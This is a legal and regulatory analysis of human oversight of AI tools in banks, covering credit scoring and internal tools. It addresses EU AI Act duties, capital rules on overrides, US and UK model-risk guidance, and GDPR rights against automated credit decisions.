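Once the tool is running, the deployer must monitor it on the basis of the instructions for use. If the bank has reason to think using tool A as instructed endangers people's fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend the tool. It must also report serious incidents immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a credit score could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. A bank that is its own provider must still report to the authority.

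Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short compared with a five-year loan, and a refused applicant may complain after it has passed. The duty also covers only what the system records, so a log may show that an officer opened tool A's result at 10:14 and refused the loan at 10:16, but not why.

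The bank must tell loan applicants that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system. This duty covers even tools that only assist with a decision about a person, so it still applies when an officer makes the decision. A clear sentence in the application process could probably satisfy it, because this duty does not require the bank to explain the score. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before subjecting staff to a high-risk system at work. Tool A assesses applicants, so the officers who use it are probably not subject to it. The employer's duty would apply if the bank used another high-risk system to rate the officers' performance.

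### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using tool A, the bank has to assess how the tool could affect people's fundamental rights. Most private companies do not have this duty, but Article 27 imposes it on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and every deployer of a tool in the Annex III entries for consumer creditworthiness or for life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives banking and insurance entities as examples of such deployers.

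In the assessment, the bank describes the process in which it will use the tool, how long and how often it will use it, which groups of people the tool is likely to affect and what specific harm they could suffer. The bank also sets out how it will carry out human oversight according to the instructions for use, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. For tool A, the bank might name recent immigrants with short credit histories as a group at risk. It would then state which officer looks at their files, what that officer can see and who handles an objection, since a promise that "a human makes the final decision" gives none of these details.

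In similar cases, the bank can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, but it must update the information when circumstances change. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, though Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval.

The template for these assessments is not yet final. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invited comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version. The Commission also looked for firms willing to try the draft on one of their own systems, which would be an easy way for a bank to find out how much detail it is expected to give about oversight.

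Much of this overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the General Data Protection Regulation requires for high-risk processing of personal data. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*, written before the Digital Omnibus was final, criticised the requirement for banks to do both without a formal way of aligning them. Under the amended Article 27, a bank can cross-refer to its data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts, but it still has to cover harms that the data protection assessment missed.

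### When a customer becomes the provider

A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is initially a deployer. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. When the bank rebrands a system, the contract can allocate the provider's obligations differently.

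A bank is most likely to become a provider by accident when it modifies a vendor's system. Hogan Lovells point out that financial firms often fine-tune vendors' models on their own data or adapt them to their credit policies. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Moving a cut-off within a range the vendor allows for should therefore not count as substantial. Retraining the model on data about the bank's own borrowers may well count, unless the vendor assessed that possibility in advance.

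The change-of-purpose route matters most for language models. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, as one way a firm can become a provider. A few people in a bank's retail department could make the bank a provider by writing instructions for a general-purpose model to assess loan applicants, without training anything.

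The bank would then have to do everything a provider does, including managing the system's risks, testing its accuracy, writing the technical documentation, designing the human oversight and assessing whether the system conforms to the Act. For credit scores, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. These tasks are already hard for tool A, whose training data the bank owns, and harder for a model that another company trained on data the bank has never seen.

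The Digital Omnibus spelled out that the original provider in this situation must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that sell general-purpose assistants have a strong reason to include such a statement. A bank that ignores it would take on all of the provider's duties without a right, under this rule, to the information it needs to fulfil them.

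Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This may help a bank whose supplier is willing to support credit scoring, but is less likely to help if the supplier has prohibited that use. It is sensible for the bank to check the supplier's position before its retail department starts building.

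### What existing governance rules cover

Financial firms already have to document their decisions, control their models and report to supervisors. The AI Act therefore lets them meet some of its duties, though not human oversight, by complying with financial law.

| Duty | Who has it | Relief for a regulated financial firm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Provider | Governance rules satisfy most of it, but not the parts on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting |
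| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | None |
| Competent overseers (Article 26(2)) | Deployer | None |
| Suitable input data (Article 26(4)) | Deployer | None |
| Monitoring (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Compliance with governance rules counts as compliance |
| Keeping logs (Article 26(6)) | Deployer | The firm keeps them with its financial-law records |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Deployer | None specific to finance |

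The relief for monitoring may not cover the duties to suspend a dangerous tool and report serious incidents. Those duties are in the same subparagraph as the monitoring duty, but the relief mentions only "the monitoring obligation". A cautious bank would assume that it still has to suspend and report as the Act requires.

The European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. According to Hogan Lovells, it found no significant contradictions, but noted that the Act does not relax its requirements for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even where financial law already has extensive requirements. For example, Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to complement statistical rating models with human judgement and oversight. A bank that complies with that article may still have to prove separately that it complies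 with Articles 14 and 26 of the Act.

The Digital Omnibus did not change this. It lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties only where they duplicate requirements in certain product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which do not include banking law.

The gap is partly justified, because banking rules mainly protect the stability of banks, while the Act protects the people its high-risk systems affect. A validation team can show that tool A predicts defaults well overall without checking whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Still, the bank does not need a second oversight department, because its credit policy already states who may approve a loan and its validation team already monitors the score. It could add what these controls lack, which might include error rates by group, training on automation bias and a tested procedure for working without the score.

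### Who enforces the duties

The market surveillance authority for a bank's credit-scoring system is normally the national financial supervisor. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the supervisor that role for high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, though a member state may appoint another authority if it ensures coordination.

The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office does not supervise systems that financial institutions provide if those systems come under the financial supervisor. But if a bank buys an assistant directly from the company that trained the model, the AI Office may supervise the seller while the national authority supervises the bank's use.

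Providers and deployers that breach their main duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €4 billion could therefore be fined up to €120 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Digital Omnibus extended this treatment to small mid-caps. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A lender with 400 staff and a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million.

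These maximums cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, including the duty to appoint competent overseers. The Omnibus extended the maximums to the duties of cooperation and written agreement in Article 25. They do not cover Article 27, so the penalty for skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment depends on national law.

### Standards and guidance on oversight

If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in the Official Journal, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. No such standard is available yet for human oversight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one standard and were still developing the rest. The completed standard covers quality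 management, a duty that banks can already meet largely through their governance rules.

The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. This matters to banks and borrowers because a standard on oversight could specify technical details that Article 14 leaves open, such as how an interface should present a score.

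The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include nearly all the oversight duties. Its May 2026 draft guidelines on classification left the application of these articles to future guidelines. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) has published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. It refers to the Act as adopted in June 2024, but the Omnibus did not change Article 14, so a bank designing the next version of tool A can still use the guide.

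## Which oversight duties apply to internal tools that are not high-risk?

Tool B drafts credit memos on companies, tool C flags signs of trouble among existing borrowers, and tool D recommends trades to the treasury. If the bank limits tools B and C to the uses that keep them out of the high-risk category, the AI Act requires little for any of the three beyond supporting the AI literacy of the staff who use them. But the bank still has to oversee these tools, because banking and investment law regulates its lending and trading regardless of the software it uses.

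These rules differ in legal force. An EU regulation applies to banks directly, while a directive applies through national law. The European Banking Authority's guidelines are weaker. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply with them, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why. Authorities also publish guides, opinions and statements to explain how they interpret the law. These add no new duties, but few banks will ignore the views of the inspectors who approve their models.

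### Human judgement beside a rating model

The most specific binding rules apply to banks that use IRB models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks sort borrowers into grades, each with an estimated chance of default, and generally must hold more capital against borrowers in worse grades. Article 174 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, governs the statistical models that assign these grades.

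Under point (e), the bank must complement the model with human judgement and oversight. Its staff review the grades the model assigns to find and limit errors that come from the model's weaknesses. They must take into account all relevant information that the model does not use. The bank must also document how it combines human judgement with the model's results.

Suppose the model reads a furniture maker's annual accounts and gives the company a grade with a 2% chance of default. The credit analyst knows that a retailer that bought 40% of the company's furniture closed last month, too recently to appear in the accounts. Article 174 obliges the analyst to consider the closure. The bank's documents should already explain how its staff can change the grade. For example, an analyst might be allowed to lower it by up to two steps, with larger changes going to the head of credit risk. An analyst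 who only rereads the accounts will probably miss the same things as the model.

Article 174's requirements used to apply only if a bank used statistical models or other mechanical methods. The 2024 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, instead require banks to use statistical or other mathematical methods, and they leave point (e) unchanged. An IRB bank therefore cannot rely solely on either human judgement or a model to grade a borrower. The amendments also require a functional link between a model's inputs and outputs, which experts may determine where appropriate.

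These rules do not cover all bank lending. According to the ECB, internal models accounted for about 60% of the risk-weighted credit exposure of the banks it supervised directly in June 2024. For the rest, banks used standardised approaches, in which the law sets the risk weights. Article 174 does not apply to those loans, so two banks could use identical copies of tool B and have different legal duties.

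### Who may override a grade, and what happens afterwards

Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to document in advance when staff may override the inputs or outputs of the grading process, and who is responsible for approving overrides. The bank must record each override and the staff responsible. It must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, including the results for each person who made overrides.

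For example, suppose analysts moved 200 companies from a grade with a 4% default rate to one with a 2% rate. About four of the companies should default within a year if the analysts' grades were right, and about eight if the model's grades were right. If nine default, the model's grades look better than the analysts', because nine or more defaults would happen only about one time in fifty at a true rate of 2%. That calculation assumes the companies default independently, which is a poor assumption in a recession.

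The results for one analyst are harder to interpret. An analyst who correctly upgraded 20 companies to a grade with a 2% chance of default would have a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of them default. A bank that disciplined analysts over single defaults would mostly punish them for bad luck and teach them to accept the model's grade. The analysis is useful only when an analyst has made many overrides or the bank combines several years of results.

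Supervisors also want these records to check whether overrides are too generous. Upgrading a company reduces the capital the bank has to hold, which benefits a bank under pressure to save capital. An analyst who has a good relationship with a client may also be inclined to upgrade it. If nearly all overrides improve the grade, the supervisor can ask why the bank's staff so rarely have negative information that isn't in the model.

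The European Banking Authority's guidelines on estimating default risk, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), allow human judgement at three points. An analyst can score a qualitative variable within the model, such as the quality of a company's management. The analyst can also override an input, for example by excluding a one-off warehouse sale from the company's profit. Finally, the analyst can override the grade itself. The bank needs clear criteria for the qualitative scores so that different analysts give similar companies the same score.

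The guidelines also ask banks to check whether human judgement improves a model's results. *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (Better Regulation, 2017) tells banks to justify the use of judgement, analyse its effect on the model's performance, and document the experts, criteria and reasoning involved. *Human Judgement*, an Open Risk Manual wiki entry that restates the guidelines, says a bank should compare the model's performance before and after staff override its outputs. If overrides make the predictions significantly worse, the bank must correct how staff use overrides. If there are many overrides, the bank should improve the model.

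A delegated regulation from the European Commission (2022) sets out the method supervisors must follow when they assess IRB models, including how a bank monitors its overrides. That method may change because the 2024 amendments gave the European Banking Authority until 10 July 2026 to draft new standards on how supervisors assess the grading process.

### What the ECB expects when the model uses machine learning

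The ECB's guide to internal models (2026) applies these rules to IRB models that use machine learning. It expects anyone who overrides such a model to understand in depth the factors behind the original result and to first consult the bank's explainability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. If the model uses many inputs, the analyst should also record what information the model missed and why that information matters.

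The ECB wants banks to treat an excessive number of overrides, or a build-up of poor justifications for them, as a strong sign that the model's design may be flawed. This is reasonable, because experienced analysts who keep disagreeing with a model have probably noticed a real fault. But the ECB's approach also gives the model's developers a reason to want fewer overrides. If a bank set its credit department a target for reducing overrides, it could make the model look better without improving it, and would encourage automation bias.

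The ECB expects the bank's internal policies to define the purpose and limitations of a machine-learning model, including situations that may need human intervention. This expectation applies to models that the ECB has approved for calculating capital. However, a footnote in the ECB's guide says that banks are expected to have an effective model risk management framework for *all* models in use. This broader expectation covers Tools C and D even if they are not used to calculate capital, but the guide does not specify what the framework should contain for them.

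The guide is not binding. The ECB says that the guide does not go beyond existing law, and that a bank may depart from a "best practice" if it complies with the law in another way. But a bank needs the ECB's approval to use an internal model, and the ECB can attach limitations and deadlines to that approval.

Tool B raises a problem that Article 174 was not written for. In an IRB bank, a rating model separate from tool B assigns the grade, and an analyst reviews it as part of credit approval. If the analyst bases that review on tool B's memo, a language model has supplied much of the judgement that is meant to be human. The memo and the rating model both rely on the company's accounts, so they may well have the same errors and omissions. The bank could reduce this risk by having the analyst speak to the company, or look for recent news about it, before opening the memo.

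### Lending rules for every bank

A bank that uses the standardised approach is still subject to Article 79 of the Capital Requirements Directive, as implemented in national law. The article requires sound and well-defined criteria for granting credit and a clear process for approving it. The European Banking Authority explains how these requirements apply to automated models in its 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, which have applied to new loans since June 2021.

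The guidelines cover lending to companies as well as consumers. If a bank uses an automated model to assess creditworthiness or make credit decisions, it should understand the model's method, input data, assumptions, limitations and outputs. It should have procedures to detect bias and check data quality, be able to trace how the model produced an output, and regularly test outputs against actual outcomes. The ordinary credit process should include overrides, routes for escalating difficult cases and quantitative limits, and the bank should document how it uses the model's output in its decisions.

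Tool B ends its memo with a recommendation on whether to lend, so the bank should assume that these guidelines apply. Some of them are hard to apply to a language model. The bank can save the prompt, the source documents and the model version, but these records do not explain why the memo emphasised one risk and ignored another. Testing recommendations against outcomes is also difficult, because the bank never learns whether a company it refused would have repaid. One partial solution is to have analysts write their own memos for a random sample of applicants and compare the two recommendations.

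Tool C comes under the part of the guidelines on monitoring existing loans. Banks should set trigger levels for early warnings and decide in advance who must follow them up. If tool C flags a shrinking account balance, it should be clear which account manager looks into it, how soon, and when the case goes to a more senior colleague. The bank does not meet this expectation if nobody reads the warnings, even if tool C is accurate.

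If the bank built tool C by adapting its IRB model, the ECB asks it to watch for bias that the adaptation could introduce, for instance through added data on customers' online behaviour.

### Insurers and investment firms

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on AI governance and risk management. It covers AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk, such as tools for handling claims or pricing car insurance.

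EIOPA addresses the opinion to national supervisors and bases it on existing law, mainly insurers' duty under the Solvency II directive to have an effective system of governance. That duty is binding, but the opinion is guidance. An insurer should first assess each system's risks, then choose controls in proportion to them. The opinion covers fairness, data, documentation, explainability, human oversight and security. Oversight should continue throughout the system's life, with clear roles and suitable training for staff. The insurer's management body remains responsible for the use of AI. A tool that suggests which claims to examine more closely would normally need more oversight than one that sorts the post.

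In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) took a similar position in a public statement on AI in retail investment services. The binding rules come from the MiFID II directive, which requires investment firms to act in their clients' best interests, organise themselves properly and keep records. An adviser who asks a chatbot which fund suits a client is still giving regulated advice. ESMA says that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. It also warns about staff relying too heavily on AI, and its statement covers publicly available chatbots that employees use without their managers' knowledge.

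Tool D is outside ESMA's statement because the bank's treasury has no retail clients, but other parts of MiFID II may still apply. EU law treats trading in financial instruments as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with limited or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way need tested systems, trading limits and a way to cancel all their orders at once. These rules don't apply to Tool D as long as it only recommends trades and the dealer works out and places the orders. If the dealer clicks "accept" and software then chooses the timing and size of each order, the bank is probably trading algorithmically.

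### The United States: guidance without enforceable standards

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the US guidance on model risk that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter introducing the new text, replaces both SR 11-7 (the main guidance, from 2011) and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the agency's examiner handbook on model risk management and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

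The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Tool C is probably a model if it estimates each borrower's chance of default from dozens of signals, but it is not one if it only sends a warning whenever a balance falls by 30%.

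The agencies focus more on the controls around a model than on the people who use its results. Users should clearly understand a model's limitations, tell its developers about unexpected results and supplement its output with other analysis. If a bank wants to use a model for something new, it should consider further analysis and review its controls. If the bank needs to use a model before validating it, it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and perhaps restrict its use. The agencies do not ask for a person to approve each output, or for a record of each override like the one Article 172 requires in the EU.

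They do describe "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts. The experts need the knowledge to question the model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence in the bank to get it changed. A junior analyst who doubts tool D's forecasts but cannot get the treasury to listen does not provide effective challenge. The more important a model is, the more rigorous its oversight should be. Models that help manage a bank's financial risks generally count as riskier than other models, so tool D may deserve close attention even though it never affects a customer.

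The guidance in SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and most US banks are smaller. However, the agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, they could act against a bank that lost a lot of money by trusting a model that nobody checked.

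### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI are still covered. Tool B is excluded because it is a language model, and its written memo would also fit poorly with a definition based on quantitative estimates. A conventional statistical model that gave the credit committee the same recommendation as a number would be covered.

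It is odd that language models currently get the least specific guidance, because they need the most supervision. They are harder to test than conventional models and can state an invented fact as confidently as a true one. The agencies may have had a good reason not to apply the old methods to them, since it is unclear how to validate a free-text memo the way one validates a default estimate.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks should not treat the exclusion of generative AI as regulatory relief. It predicts that examiners will keep asking, on safety and soundness grounds, how banks monitor, test and challenge the technology. It also points out that the US Government Accountability Office considered SR 11-7 a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though the agencies called it guidance. That comparison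 is limited, because the agencies have now expressly promised not to criticise banks for non-compliance. The article also overstates its case when it calls the new guidance silent on what replaces the old expectations. The footnote that excludes generative AI says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls. This is not much help to banks, which must set their own standard, but it does rule out having no controls.

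PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a June Reuters report that regulators have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September. The OCC (2026) has also published a framework for examiners on Super Intelligence (SI), the term that US federal documents now use for AI. Examiners may therefore ask about tool B despite the April exclusion.

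The agencies also announced in April that they planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### The United Kingdom: a broader definition of a model

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. The statement took effect a year later and applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover how a bank identifies and classifies its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage when they perform poorly, such as by restricting their use. The bank must make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

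SS1/23 applies well beyond capital models. The 2022 consultation draft, the Bank of England's *Model risk management principle for banks*, defined a model as a quantitative method whose output could be quantitative or qualitative, and the final statement also includes qualitative outputs. A language model can meet this definition because it is a statistical method that turns input data into output, which need not be a number. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, so tool B can count as a model in London even though the US agencies leave it out of their guidance.

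The UK regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if these are not models. If tool C uses fixed rules, a British bank should therefore still consider whether it needs validation, whereas the US guidance excludes it.

Like the US guidance, SS1/23 sets expectations, not rules. Unlike the US regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has not promised to refrain from criticising banks that fall short of them. It can treat serious failings as evidence that a bank has breached the PRA's binding rules on risk management and governance. The UK also kept Articles 172 and 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation when it left the EU, so its IRB banks have had the same basic duties on human judgement and overrides as EU banks.

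### Applying the rules to the three tools

The table assumes that the bank uses IRB models for its company loans and is large enough for each country's guidance to apply. "Binding" refers to the general legal duty, and "guidance" to what the authorities say about fulfilling it.

| Tool | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: drafts credit memos on companies | Binding: sound credit approval; Articles 172 and 174 if staff use the memo to review a grade. Guidance: loan origination guidelines | Binding: safe and sound practices. Guidance: SR 26-2 excludes it | Binding: risk management rules; rules on grades as in the EU. Guidance: SS1/23, if the bank treats it as a model |
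| C: warns of trouble among borrowers | Binding: sound credit monitoring. Guidance: loan origination guidelines; ECB expectation for all models | Binding: safe and sound practices. Guidance: SR 26-2, unless it uses only fixed rules | Binding: risk management rules. Guidance: SS1/23, perhaps even for fixed rules |
| D: recommends treasury trades | Binding: sound governance and risk control; algorithmic trading rules if software places the orders. Guidance: ECB expectation for all models | Binding: safe and sound practices. Guidance: SR 26-2, unless generative or agentic | Binding: risk management rules. Guidance: SS1/23 |

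### Is internal use lightly regulated?

The bank has much more freedom with tool B than with a high-risk tool. It does not have to design tool B's screen in line with Article 14 of the AI Act, appoint overseers under Article 26, assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights or tell the company that it uses AI. A bank that asks its lawyers only about the AI Act could easily conclude that it may use tool B however it likes.

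That conclusion would be wrong for an IRB bank, which in one respect has stricter duties for tool B than for a high-risk tool. The AI Act requires that overseers can override a high-risk system, but it does not require the bank to check whether their overrides were sound. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires the bank to check this for each person responsible for overrides, and it is enforceable now, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties.

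In the US, the claim is closer to the truth. A bank that uses tool B has a general duty to operate safely and soundly, but little written guidance on what this means for a language model. Supervisors are paying more attention, though. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter, who in October described banking regulators' growing efforts to contain AI risks. This attention can change a bank's behaviour without any new rule, but a bank can't easily plan for supervisors' questions before it has seen them.

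The bigger weakness, in every country discussed here, is that most of these rules protect the bank and its depositors, which suits tool D better than tool B. If the memo includes a made-up lawsuit against the furniture maker and the committee refuses the loan, the bank loses a little interest, but the company may have to close. EU law offers the company one modest remedy. Article 431 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to explain their rating decisions to companies that apply for loans and ask for an explanation, in writing if requested. If the explanation mentions the lawsuit, the owner could then point out that it doesn't exist.

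## What is added when the decision concerns a consumer's credit?

A consumer refused a loan has more rights against the bank than the furniture maker does. They can ask how the bank assessed them, put their side to a member of staff and request a review. If no person really made the decision, the refusal may also be illegal. The bank therefore needs staff who can answer individual applicants, as well as people who oversee the tool.

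Three EU laws create most of these rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The second Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the decision. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation if the bank based its decision on a high-risk tool's output.

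### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. A bank can therefore breach it even if no applicant objects.

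The prohibition has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Suppose the bank wanted tool A to refuse loans under €2,000 without an officer. It would probably argue that this was necessary for the contract, but an applicant could reply that an officer is able to assess a small loan. If the bank relied on consent instead, that consent would have to be freely given, and an applicant who can only get a loan by agreeing to an automated decision has little real choice. The bank could solve that by offering an officer's assessment to anyone who prefers it, though it would then have to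 keep the officers it hoped to do without.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores consumers and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

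Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

SCHUFA's position would have left the loan applicant without an explanation from anyone. If the score only prepared the lender's decision, the agency had made no decision itself and did not have to explain the score. The lender might have had to explain its decision, but it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU wanted to avoid this gap in protection.

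The Court considered three conditions. First, there must be a "decision", a term the Court found broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was not in dispute because software produced the score. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On this condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself the decision.

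The outcome therefore depends on how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out. The same score could be an automated decision if one bank draws strongly on it and only information if another gives it little weight, and the agency may not know how much weight each bank gives it. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". The finding also concerned only bad scores, so a lender that carefully examines applicants with high scores before granting loans can still be drawing strongly on the score when it refuses applicants with low ones.

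### Is tool A's score the decision?

In the SCHUFA case, one company calculated the score and another used it. With tool A, the bank does both, and an officer is involved after the score is calculated and before credit is refused. The bank will say that the officer's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22, which is true only if the officer really decides. In guidelines from 2018, the European data protection authorities wrote that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

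Suppose tool A marks 1,000 applications red in a month and officers refuse 970 of them. A court following the SCHUFA reasoning could conclude that the red mark was the decision. The bank might answer that its officers examined all 1,000 files and agreed with the tool on 970, which is quite possible if the tool is accurate. The judgment does not address this argument, because the Court accepted the finding about lenders' behaviour without asking why they followed the score. The argument should succeed if it is true, since Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated means, and an officer who examines a file and agrees with the tool has still made a decision. But the GDPR requires the bank to demonstrate compliance, so it would need evidence of what its officers did.

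The bank also has to consider whether the credit bureau has itself made a decision about the applicant by producing a score. The bureau probably has if the credit policy rejects everyone below a certain bureau score before tool A runs, but probably hasn't if tool A uses the score as one input among dozens.

### How much explanation the applicant can expect

When Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

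An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Her credit score was in fact good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports, so knowing it could not help her understand the refusal. She had already won a ruling that the agency owed her information. The remaining dispute was over what the agency had to do in practice.

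The Court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used in the decision. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, highlights this part of the ruling. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

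For tool A, this rules out sending the applicant several hundred decision trees, or a sentence saying that the bank considers income, debts and payment history, which would be true of every applicant. A better explanation would be that the applicant's average monthly income appeared as €600 because the account showed a salary of €2,400 for only six of the past 24 months, and that with a full record the estimated chance of default would have been 5% instead of 11%. The applicant could check that explanation and would know what to send the bank.

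Credit agencies and software vendors often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that, after the ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A bank that buys credit scores should therefore make sure its contract lets it obtain that information.

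In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for breaking these rules. The company's software had refused credit card applications from people with good credit, and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when the applicants asked.

This right is limited to Article 22 decisions, though, so an applicant whose file an officer carefully reviewed may have a weaker claim to an explanation under the GDPR than one refused by software alone. The officer may still have relied on a wrong figure from tool A. Consumer credit law now covers most of this gap.

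### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a Digital Omnibus package, separate from the package of the same name that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The proposal would reword Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The second change matters more to lenders because it would remove the obvious objection to letting tool A refuse small loans by itself. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

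EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal no longer frames the rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had similar doubts, since an early Council text, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to drop the restructuring. A later compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, again discussed whether a firm may automate a decision that a person could also take. Restoring the wording of a right would therefore not settle how much lenders may automate.

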